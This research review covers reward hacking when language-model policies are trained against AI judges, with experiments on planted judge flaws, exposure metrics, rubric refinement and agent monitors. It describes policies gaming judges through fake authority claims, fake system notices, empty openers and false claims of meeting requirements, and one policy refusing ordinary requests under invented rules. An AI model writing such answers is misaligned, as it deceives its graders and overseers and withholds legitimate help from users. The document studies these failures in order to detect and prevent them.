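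In a published example, the user wanted a Python script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. Rather than simply refuse, this policy wrote a script and then restated the user's request with extra requirements, including two headings with exact wording and a particular last word. It answered this stricter request, declared the answer correct and added dozens of markers announcing the end of the text. GPT-4.1 mistook the extra requirements for the user's own and marked o3-mini down for not following them. The policy's answer included a claim that the script had passed a test on a Mac, but the script probably doesn't run, because it calls a screenshot function that its video library does not appear to have.

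Arena-Hard's instructions to the judge may account for some of the difference between the two parts of the benchmark. The judge must write its own answer to hard prompts before comparing the other two, but it doesn't have to do this for creative-writing prompts. In Zhou's arithmetic experiments, a similar requirement removed nearly all the false positives. Arena-Hard's requirement may have made GPT-4.1 less likely to accept a refusal, although the prompts and the opponents also differ.

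The same requirement did not stop the policy trained with the pairwise judge. In the screenshot example, GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer first, but the policy's text was already in its prompt. GPT-4.1 followed the extra requirements and produced a near copy of the policy's script, so the policy's answer then seemed better to it. A judge that had to answer before seeing any candidate would have avoided this mistake.

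### What made the reasoning judges different

To find out why GPT-OSS-120B preferred the policies trained against reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues varied how they built the judges. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on 738 fixed examples and the result of training a policy against that judge. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100 so that perfect agreement is 100.

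| Judge | Agreement | GPT-OSS-120B's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Scores rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Scores rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Scores rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Scores rose, then fell |
| 8B, distilled from low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium effort |
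| 8B, distilled from medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better, especially for Qwen2.5 |
| 4B, distilled from high-effort reasoning | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| 8B, distilled from high-effort reasoning | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

A judge's static agreement poorly predicted how the policies trained against it would score. Three of the judges had an agreement of about 86, but the policies trained against them received high, middling and low scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Policies still hacked the judge with the highest agreement, which used rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each prompt. Rubrics raised the original Qwen3-14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only two points after fine-tuning.

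Reasoning alone was not enough either. When Liu and colleagues skipped distillation and trained reasoning judges only by reinforcement learning, policies hacked them much as they had hacked the non-reasoning judges. Using the original Qwen3-4B model as a reasoning judge, without fine-tuning, also led to little improvement. Among the distilled judges, policies scored higher on average when trained with judges that reasoned longer. The judges distilled from low-, medium- and high-effort reasoning wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, respectively, before a verdict.

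Liu and colleagues conclude that access to GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was essential, and they suggest that supervising a judge's reasoning may work better than supervising only its verdicts. But a judge trained to reason like GPT-OSS-120B could also learn that model's mistakes.

### Better rewards or shared errors

The rising scores therefore have two possible explanations. Reasoning judges may make fewer errors, so a policy would have less to exploit and would gain more by improving. Or distillation may have passed GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses on to the small judges, so that a policy exploiting a small judge also scored well when GPT-OSS-120B graded it. If so, the non-reasoning judges looked worse partly because GPT-OSS-120B did not share their errors and gave lower scores to policies that exploited them.

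Training against a reasoning judge can improve performance as measured by an exact check. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a Qwen3-1.7B policy on mathematics problems without reference answers, using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. The best of three discriminative reward models raised it only to 36.1%. Those models were much smaller than the reasoning judge, but size can't explain the whole difference, because a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters raised accuracy to 38.8%. Accuracy reached 41.3% when the training judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the model that gave full marks to an invented refusal.

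Their evidence on open-ended requests is weaker. A Qwen3-1.7B policy trained on its own pairwise verdicts improved from 6.4% to 8.5% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts and from 6.9% to 14.7% on creative writing, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Training with one of the discriminative reward models led to a slightly higher creative-writing score, 15.8%. These small improvements may be real, but Liu and colleagues' results show that GPT-4.1's preference alone can't establish that.

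The most similar experiment by another team reached the opposite result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using online DPO, in which a judge compares fresh pairs of the policy's answers throughout training. As a stand-in for true preference, they used a Qwen3-32B model trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit, and it gave its verdicts without reasoning. Smaller reasoning judges agreed with this model more often than non-reasoning judges of the same size did, but by its ratings, training with the non-reasoning judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Training with one version of a reasoning judge, which had 79.2% accuracy, also produced a better policy than training with a later version that had 82.3%.

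The two studies may be more compatible than they appear. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only by reinforcement learning, and the judges that Liu and colleagues trained this way also did badly. In both studies, the stand-in gave the highest ratings to policies whose judges reached verdicts much as it did. This would make sense if judges trained to resemble the stand-in also shared its preferences. Raychev and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own result but have not tested it.

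Raychev and colleagues ran a small check with a different judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, which compared stories from two pairs of policies. If the stand-in's ratings follow the standard Elo formula, the policies trained without a reasoning judge should have won about 69% and 82% of these comparisons. Qwen3-235B preferred them in only 17 of 40 (42.5%) and 25 of 40 (62.5%). This suggests that part of their advantage was specific to the stand-in, although the sample is small and the researchers call the check inconclusive. No human raters compared the stories. In the first pair, the policy trained without a reasoning judge got a high rating from the stand-in even though 94% of its stories began with the same line.

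Shared error is a much better explanation for the Llama policy's late answers. Nobody who asked for an essay on good habits would prefer a refusal that cites rules the platform doesn't have. The slower gains before step 700 are harder to interpret because some may reflect better answers. Human ratings of answers from several stages of training would help show when the answers stopped improving.

It is also unclear how often training would produce such a widely effective exploit. The policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did worse on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that judges from other companies lack. However, in Zhou's experiments, wrong answers learned against a Gemma judge also fooled a Qwen judge more often, which gives some reason to expect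 wider transfer. Both OpenAI models date from 2025, and newer judges may be better at recognizing invented rules.

One possible fix is to retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers. Whitehouse and colleagues found that such data mattered, because judges trained on other models' answers improved on their own static tests but didn't produce better policies. Liu and colleagues trained their judges only on other models' answers. But if GPT-OSS-120B labeled the new data, it would probably give the refusals high scores again, and the retrained judge would learn to reward them even more reliably. The labels would have to come from people or from a judge that doesn't accept the invented rules.

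## Which flaws a policy finds first

A policy can exploit a flaw in a judge only if it sometimes writes answers that trigger the flaw. For example, training against Omni-Judge did not collapse because the policy never wrote most of the strings that fooled the judge. Two controlled studies from 2026 examine which flaws a policy finds and when. Lyu and colleagues planted flawed answers in the policy and trained it against existing judges with their own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues instead planted a flaw in the judge's score, using CHERRL, a test environment for rubric-based training.

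### Fourteen patterns planted in the policy

Lyu and colleagues collected 14 patterns that had fooled judges in earlier studies. These include a lone opening brace, random characters, "Thought process:", a fake system notice and two empty assurances. One assurance is a claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct"), and the other is an announcement of a proof that never follows.

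The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judges could see the reference answers. On its own, the policy wrote the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each level. This let them vary how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

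Before reinforcement learning, they measured both quantities. They sampled 4,000 answers from each fine-tuned policy to find its propensity *p*, the share of answers that showed a given pattern. They also submitted each pattern as the answer to 471 problems to find the judge's false-positive rate (FPR). The product of the two is the pattern's exposure. Each training step used 256 answers, so the number of rewarded answers with the pattern to expect per step, at the start of training, is

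$$256 \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

In one case, the policy used the authority claim in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. At 256 answers per step, that gives about 3.3 rewarded answers per step. The judge accepted the announced proof on 90% of problems, but the policy wrote it in only 0.59% of answers, which gives about 1.4 per step. In training, the policy exploited the authority claim, although a developer who looked only at the judge's acceptance rates would have worried more about the announced proof.

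### Exposure and the order of exploitation

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps against seven judges. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice, and a rule checked the answers. A pattern counted as exploited if the share of answers that were wrong, showed the pattern and still got the judge's approval was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row.

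In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six of the runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

The false-positive rate does better at the easier task of predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. Lyu and colleagues measured the chance that a score ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, where guessing gives 0.5. Over the 24 runs with their four main judges, exposure reached 0.974 and the false-positive rate 0.937. Testing the judge with known strings is therefore already useful, and sampling the policy mostly adds information about which pattern the policy will exploit first. The judge's static accuracy scored 0.379, so choosing the more accurate judge would have been worse than guessing.

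The two verifiers from the study by Huang and colleagues show why accuracy can mislead. On the policy's own answers, the fine-tuned verifier was 97.9% accurate and the untrained one 93.3%. But the fine-tuned verifier accepted the opening brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the untrained one. These rates help explain why the untrained verifier held up better in the rerun described earlier. Only the starting policy that gave the untrained verifier the highest exposure exploited it.

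Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would begin. The patterns had each collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before they counted as exploited. If a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling its exposure should halve the wait. The researchers' fit is close to this:

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

Here *x* is the exposure, measured in rewarded answers per step, and *t* is the step at which exploitation begins. An exposure of 2 gives step 138, and an exposure of 4 gives step 67.

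### Six runs with two patterns

Planting 14 patterns in about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples is far from ordinary training. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments in which only two patterns were present, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern, while either the false-positive rate or propensity pointed to the other. The table gives false-positive rates in brackets after each pattern:

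| Judge | Exploited first | Exposure | Other pattern | Exposure | Predicted step | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Authority claim (61%) | 3.33 | Announced proof (90%) | 1.35 | 82 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Authority claim (61%) | 3.37 | Announced proof (90%) | 0.89 | 81 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening brace (69%) | 4.33 | "Thought process:" (86%) | 1.46 | 62 | 40 |
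| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening brace (69%) | 4.55 | "Thought process:" (86%) | 1.24 | 59 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Announced proof (90%) | 3.23 | Fake system notice (30%) | 1.43 | 84 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Announced proof (90%) | 3.66 | Fake system notice (30%) | 1.55 | 74 | 50 |

Exposure identified the right pattern in all six runs, even though the judge accepted the other pattern more often in the first four and the policy wrote the other pattern more often in the last two. Exploitation always began earlier than the central prediction but within the predicted range, which was wide (steps 44 to 153 for the first run).

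The researchers had decided to train a policy only if the higher exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest. In the table, it is more than twice the other pattern's. These runs therefore show that exposure can determine which pattern a policy finds first when the gap is large, but they provide little evidence about small gaps.

### Blocking a pattern and later takeovers

A developer who discovers a flaw will probably patch it. To simulate this, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which of the remaining patterns would come first in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone did so in none.

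In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This did not change the outcome, because the policy had been exploiting another pattern and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Blocking a single string therefore delays exploitation only slightly when other patterns also have high exposure.

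The failed prediction shows a limit of exposure as a measure. It pointed to the fake system notice, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. But the judge also accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers in general, so under GRPO's group comparison the notice had little advantage over an average answer. A refined score takes this into account:

$$\frac{p\,(\text{FPR} - q)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

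Here *q* is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. With *q* at 0.26, each authority claim has an expected advantage of about 0.80, compared with 0.09 for each system notice. The policy exploited the authority claim in this run, but the refined score ranked that flaw second, behind the announced proof, so the score would have predicted this case wrongly too.

The first pattern a policy exploits may not last. In three of the six runs with two patterns, use of the other pattern also rose sharply, 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, and it had replaced the first by step 300. Three other runs also had a second exploit. In all six, the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate.

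The group comparison also explains this. Once most answers in a group are authority claims, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%. An announced proof, accepted 90% of the time, beats that average and keeps spreading if the policy still writes it. In one run the policy had stopped writing announced proofs by then, and the authority claim stayed. Exposure at the start therefore helps predict the first exploit, while the false-positive rate matters more for what replaces it.

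### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues found exploitation in 12 runs, all of which used hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. They ran 12 pairs of experiments that differed only in whether the prompts were hard or easy (solved five to seven times in eight). The policy exploited the judge on the hard prompts in seven pairs and on the easy prompts in none. Some patterns did not spread on easy prompts even with an exposure as high as 9.4.

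Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers on hard prompts and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Honest attempts usually succeed on easy prompts, so a pattern that a judge accepts 61% of the time does no better than average there, though it does far better than average on hard prompts.

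The hard and easy prompts also came from two datasets in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But the difference in acceptance rates held within one of the datasets. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern without any training, so GRPO's group comparison can't explain that result. Most of the models it tested in text-based games exploited planted loopholes more often as the games became harder.

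### When the training settings change

Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within runs that shared training settings. When those settings differ, the starting policy predicts timing less well. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained policies on programming problems with loopholes in the tests. In one version, the policy could supply its own test function and so pass without solving the problem. No judge was involved, and the policy was rewarded whenever it used the loophole successfully.

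Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers hacked the tests. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. With the same starting policy, onset also varied with the order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate. Onset came earlier when training started with easy prompts. They suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts for late in training, and that correct answers to those prompts are rarer and so compete less with hacks the policy has already found.

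SimHack is a small simulator that tracks the chance of a correct, hacked or other answer for each prompt. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the researchers used it to predict the median onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new combinations of settings, with an error of 11.3%. An estimate from five actual runs with the target settings had an error of 23.5%, which shows how much onset varies between identical runs. Prompt orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four ordinary orders. The simulator needs example runs in which hacking occurs, so it can't predict hacking through a loophole that has not appeared in any of them.

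### A bonus planted in the judge

CHERRL gives each answer two scores. A Qwen3.5-27B judge grades the answer against a rubric, which produces the clean score. The same model then checks for one planted feature and returns *b*, which is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The training reward is

$$R = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

An answer with a clean score of 0.6 gets a bonus of 0.5 if it contains the feature, for a total of 1.1. Only the total affects training, but the researchers record both the clean score and the bonus. When the total rises and the clean score doesn't, they can see that the bonus is responsible.

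The clean score is still a language model's judgment. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps using the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference is small compared with a bonus of 0.5, but the check doesn't test whether the rubrics were good.

Wang and colleagues tested four bonuses, which rewarded a particular word or phrase, blessing phrases, self-praise and a three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench, a medical one. Reward hacking appeared in six of these eight settings, which the table shows. The final column gives the HealthBench score for the medical runs and the IFBench score for the others. Training without a bonus gave 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench.

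| Training data | Bonus for | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | "Feel free" closings | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | "Empower" and related words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

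Onset here means the step at which the gap between the total and clean scores and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature had both passed their thresholds. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The choice of thresholds made little difference in most runs, but the onset for the three-part format ranged from step 301 to step 443.

Self-praise did the most damage, even though the policy found it last. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus finished 6.7 points below its starting score of 42.8 on HealthBench and 8.0 points below its starting score of 31.7 on IFBench.

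### Features that occur in good answers

The odds ratio in the table compares how often a feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before hacking began. Suppose 20% of successful answers contain self-praise, so the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If 32% of unsuccessful answers contain it, the odds are 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. The ratio is 0.25/0.47, about 0.53. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

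The policy tended to find features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the clean score spreads such features along with the successful answers that contain them. A feature typical of poor answers comes with a lower rubric score, which offsets some of its bonus. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a pattern must score better than its group to spread.

The evidence for the odds ratio is limited to six runs across two datasets, plus a few repeats with a different bonus. The features may also have differed in how often the starting policy wrote them. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why the other two settings showed no hacking, but they don't report the starting rates next to the onsets. Those rates would help separate the effect of rarity from that of the odds ratio. For "feel free" closings, onset also came earlier with a larger bonus,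 at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

How fast a feature spread after onset seemed to depend on how easily the policy could write it. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which the untrained policy produced in only 66% of 300 attempts when directly asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

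### Finding the onset in training logs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language-model agent could find the onset without seeing the clean score. The agent received the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from a finished run. It could read answers from any step, count phrases and run its own analysis code. It typically compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and then narrowed down when the change began.

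The best version used Qwen3.5-plus and detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of when hacking began fell within the reference range in four runs and was five and six steps early in the other two. Its estimates differed from the single onset steps in the table above by an average of 20 steps, mostly because the change in the three-part format run was gradual. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps running on the same Qwen model. A simpler monitor that examined a few answers at 16 fixed steps missed the hacking in three runs, and giving it the scores as well did not help.

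The agent cost about five cents per run, which a developer could easily afford. But the test included only runs with hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The agent also had the complete log, including late answers in which the planted feature was obvious, while a monitor working during training would have to recognize the change before it became common. Each run had only one planted feature, which left visible traces in the text, but a policy trained against an ordinary judge may exploit several biases at once.

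### Training without planted flaws

Neither study shows how often ordinary training leads to reward hacking. Lyu and colleagues ran three controls with no planted patterns, using hard prompts and the most vulnerable of their four main judges. None showed exploitation within 300 steps. The original policy produced the patterns so rarely that, even if a judge had accepted every one, training would have begun with fewer than 0.03 rewarded answers per step. In the main runs, the lowest rate that led to exploitation was 1.92 per step, about 70 times higher.

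However, 300 steps produced only 76,800 answers, while the policy in the run by Huang and colleagues had generated about 3.7 million before the training reward surged. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes another case with no planted flaw that a 300-step experiment would have missed. Around step 400, the share of a Qwen3-4B policy's SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. The policy had started using headings, bullet points and bold text, a style that the judge accepted. The other models and reward combinations in the same experiments showed nothing unusual.

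Researchers plant flaws partly because waiting for models to exploit existing ones is unreliable. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to hack through reinforcement learning was harder than expected, even on programming problems with known exploits. In later work, EleutherAI used fine-tuning instead and perfectly separated exploit types that would become common from those that would not. The group warns that this test was probably too easy, because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that were not.

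Planting a pattern in a policy allows a causal test, because researchers can change how often the policy writes the pattern without changing the judge. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, policies exploited none of the patterns planted at 0.3%, 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance. CHERRL also isolates the effect of one bias, but its bonus is large and consistent, so how soon exploitation starts there doesn't show how long a policy would take to find a weaker or less reliable bias in an ordinary judge.

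Some newer judges also have fewer of the known flaws. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 strings, the opening brace, but accepted it on 84.7% of problems. When the brace made up only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, Lyu and colleagues predicted no exploitation and found none. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems. These results cover only strings that researchers already knew about. The refusals with invented rules that fooled GPT-OSS-120B were not among the 14, and researchers can't calculate a pattern's exposure until they think to look for it.

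Ordinary training can also introduce a pattern by accident. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspected that their policy had learned from a teacher model to claim that its answers met the requirements. Before reinforcement learning makes such patterns common, a developer could look for them by sampling the fine-tuned policy and checking which unusual answers the judge accepts.

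## What the cases show about the highest-scoring answers

The exploits differ according to what the judge could see. Judges with a reference answer accepted answers with almost nothing in them. Judges with a rubric gave credit for coverage, or for claims of coverage. Judges with only the prompt and the answer accepted confident mistakes and, in one case, refusals under invented rules. The table compares the main cases in which nobody planted a flaw or an exploit:

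| Case | Judge | What it saw | Exploit | Independent check | Fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | Preference model fitted to AI and human labels | Prompt, answer | Stock reassurance, harsh replies | Reading answers | New principles, less confident labels | Better by impression, no counts |
| *MiniMax-M1* | Generative reward model | Often a reference answer | Length | Task success | Recalibration during training | No figures |
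| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Question, reference answer | "Thought Process:" | Reading answers | Retraining on truncated answers | 0.1% of test strings accepted, no new policy trained |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Question, reference answer | Empty answers | Matching rule | Retraining on strings that fooled it | Collapses fell from 8 of 20 runs to none |
| Huang and colleagues | Fine-tuned 1.5B verifier behind rules | Question, reference answer | Brace, gibberish | GPT-4o | A different verifier, xVerify | No divergence by iteration 550 |
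| Froger and colleagues | Language model plus rules | Reference actions | Code in place of a message | Reading answers | Style check | No further hacking reported |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Rubric | Partly met criteria, long answers | Three frontier models | Stronger judge | Fewer wrong credits, but answers still worse without the rubric |
| Wang, Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Rubric | Claims that content was present | Regrading with quotations | Distillation before reinforcement learning | Flagged answers at 1.7%, against 75.2% |
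| He and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | Rubric | Self-praise, false counts | Reading answers | Two added criteria | Reported as solved, no counts |
| Zhou | The policy itself | Question | Neat but wrong arithmetic | Exact match | Solving the problem blind | Almost no wrong answers accepted, no gain in skill |
| Mishra and colleagues | Language model for 4 of 20 rules | Conversation | False reports of violations | Program, human labels | Programs for all the rules | False violations no longer counted |
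| Liu and colleagues | Distilled 4B reasoning judge | Prompt, answer | Refusals under invented rules | GPT-OSS-120B, then reading | New instructions for GPT-OSS-120B | Failed |

For about half of these fixes, the papers report figures from a new training run. For the others, the evidence is a test on a static set of answers, the researchers' impressions, or a rescoring of existing policies. The choice of check also determined what each team could discover. Liu and colleagues, for example, had to read the answers themselves because GPT-OSS-120B rated them favorably.

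### Why the top of the scale matters

A judge's average accuracy is little help in predicting the answers a policy will eventually write, because training gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers. This weighting follows the formula used earlier for length bias. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy gives each answer its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

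Suppose a judge accepts or rejects answers to a hard problem, and the reward is the chance of acceptance. The starting policy writes three kinds of answer. Right answers have a probability of 0.1, and the judge accepts 95% of them. Answers that contain only an opener such as "Solution" have a probability of 0.001, and the judge accepts 99% of them. Other wrong answers make up the remaining 0.899, and the judge accepts 2% of them. The judge is right 97.6% of the time on this mixture.

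The table shows the best policy for several values of β. The judge is the same in every row, and only the answers change:

| β | Right answers | Empty opener | Answers accepted | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 97.6% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 95.0% | 93.6% |
| 0.04 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 64.7% | 35.3% | 96.4% | 61.8% |
| 0.005 | 3.2% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 4.1% |

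When the penalty is strong, training against this judge works very well and the opener stays rare, but when it is weak, nearly every answer is empty. The acceptance rate rises by only four points from the second row to the last, so a developer watching the reward would see a slight improvement while the policy lost almost all of its ability.

The ratio of empty openers to right answers is 0.01 × exp(0.04/β), where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Empty openers start out 100 times rarer than right answers, and their acceptance rate is only 0.04 higher, but they become more common once β falls below about 0.0087. The coefficients in *DeepSeekMath* (0.04) and *DeepSeek-R1* (0.001) aren't directly comparable with β here, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Both Wang and Lyu et al. trained without a KL penalty.

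Improving the judge helps only if the change fixes the error that the model exploits. If the judge rejected every ordinary wrong answer, its accuracy before training would rise from 97.6% to 99.4%, but the opener's share at a β of 0.005 would still be 97%. If the judge instead accepted the opener 90% of the time rather than 99%, its accuracy would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points, but the opener would almost vanish because right answers would then score higher. A static test with a few thousand ordinary answers could not detect the second change.

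The formula describes where training leads if it continues long enough, but not how long that takes. At 256 answers per step, this policy would write a rewarded opener about once every four steps. The lowest rate that led to exploitation in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues was 1.92 per step, so a short run might well end before the policy exploited the opener.

### Reward errors among the best answers

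Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use the same formula to compare errors at different points on the scale. They rank the starting policy's answers by true quality from 0 to 1, so that an answer at 0.8 is better than 80% of the others. A flawed reward rearranges these ranks. If *u* is the rank that the reward assigns and *q*(*u*) is the true rank of the answer there, the trained policy's chance of beating a random answer from the starting policy is

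$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The factor exp(*u*/β) gives high scores far more weight than low ones. When β is 0.1, the top tenth of the scale gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

As an example, consider two rewards that make equally many ranking errors. One puts the better half of the answers in reverse order and ranks the rest correctly. The other reverses only the worse half. The formula gives these win rates:

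| β | Correct ranking | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.7% | 59.7% | 63.4% |
| 0.2 | 80.7% | 63.2% | 79.2% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 59.5% | 89.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |

Zhang and colleagues find that when a reward has errors among the better answers, quality follows the familiar pattern of rising to a peak and then falling back to roughly its starting level, while errors among the worse answers soon stop mattering. They also find that a reward that correctly ranks only the top 10% of answers comes close to the best achievable win rate once the policy has moved a moderate distance from its starting point.

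The KL divergence is the same in all three columns for a given β, so a developer can't tell good training from bad by how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

The theory assumes that answers of equal quality receive equal rewards, but in the cases they often don't. An empty opener and an ordinary wrong answer are equally worthless, yet a flawed verifier may accept one and reject the other. The general formula above covers this kind of error. The win-rate formula doesn't, and it also assumes that different answers never tie in reward.

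A rubric often gives two strong answers the same score because both meet every criterion. To break these ties, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 both answers and the current rubric, and asked it to turn the differences between the answers into new or revised criteria. They then scored a pool of answers with the new rubric, took the two best and repeated the process. For one medical question, a new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was necessary to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of two previously tied answers met it.

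They trained Qwen3-8B-Base using GRPO, with GPT-4.1-mini applying the rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared the results with answers from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The first two columns of figures are for policies trained on medical prompts. The last two show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of answers, with ties counted as disagreement:

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Agreement, stronger answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
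|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair from a good model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one pair from a better model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four such pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The original rubrics were far worse at telling strong answers apart than at telling weak ones apart, which is the problem the theory identifies. Refinement narrowed the gap, but even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the pairs of stronger answers. The policy trained on the unrefined rubric did no better than one trained to imitate a stronger model's answers (25.8% and 0.300).

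In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer but eventually declined too, so refinement delayed reward hacking but did not stop it.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so some of the increase in win rate may reflect its preferences. HealthBench is a better check because physicians wrote its rubrics. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria rewarding answers for including something carry 76.1% of HealthBench's weight, so it may also favour fuller answers. The most common rubric refinement was requiring an explicit statement or justification (16.7% of changes), while penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%. Such refinements can break ties between strong answers and still encourage the overlong answers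 that Mahmoud and colleagues observed.

### Worthless answers, ties and reversals

A judge can fail at the top of its scale by accepting worthless answers, giving good and poor answers the same full marks, or ranking worse answers above better ones. These failures affect training differently, and a fix for one may not help with another.

A judge does the most damage when it accepts worthless answers, and this failure is also the easiest to see. A person or a simple program can immediately recognize a lone brace or an empty answer. The refusals that cited invented rules were also worthless, although a judge had much more difficulty recognizing them. Once a team knows about a type of worthless answer, it can label examples correctly with little effort.

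Training can't distinguish good answers from poor ones when they receive the same reward. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the starting probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If the policy starts out announcing a derivation 20 times as often as supplying one, and both earn full marks, the optimal policy keeps that ratio. When every answer in a GRPO group gets the same reward, as often happened in the run that Wang, Shi and colleagues examined, the rubric provides no training signal.

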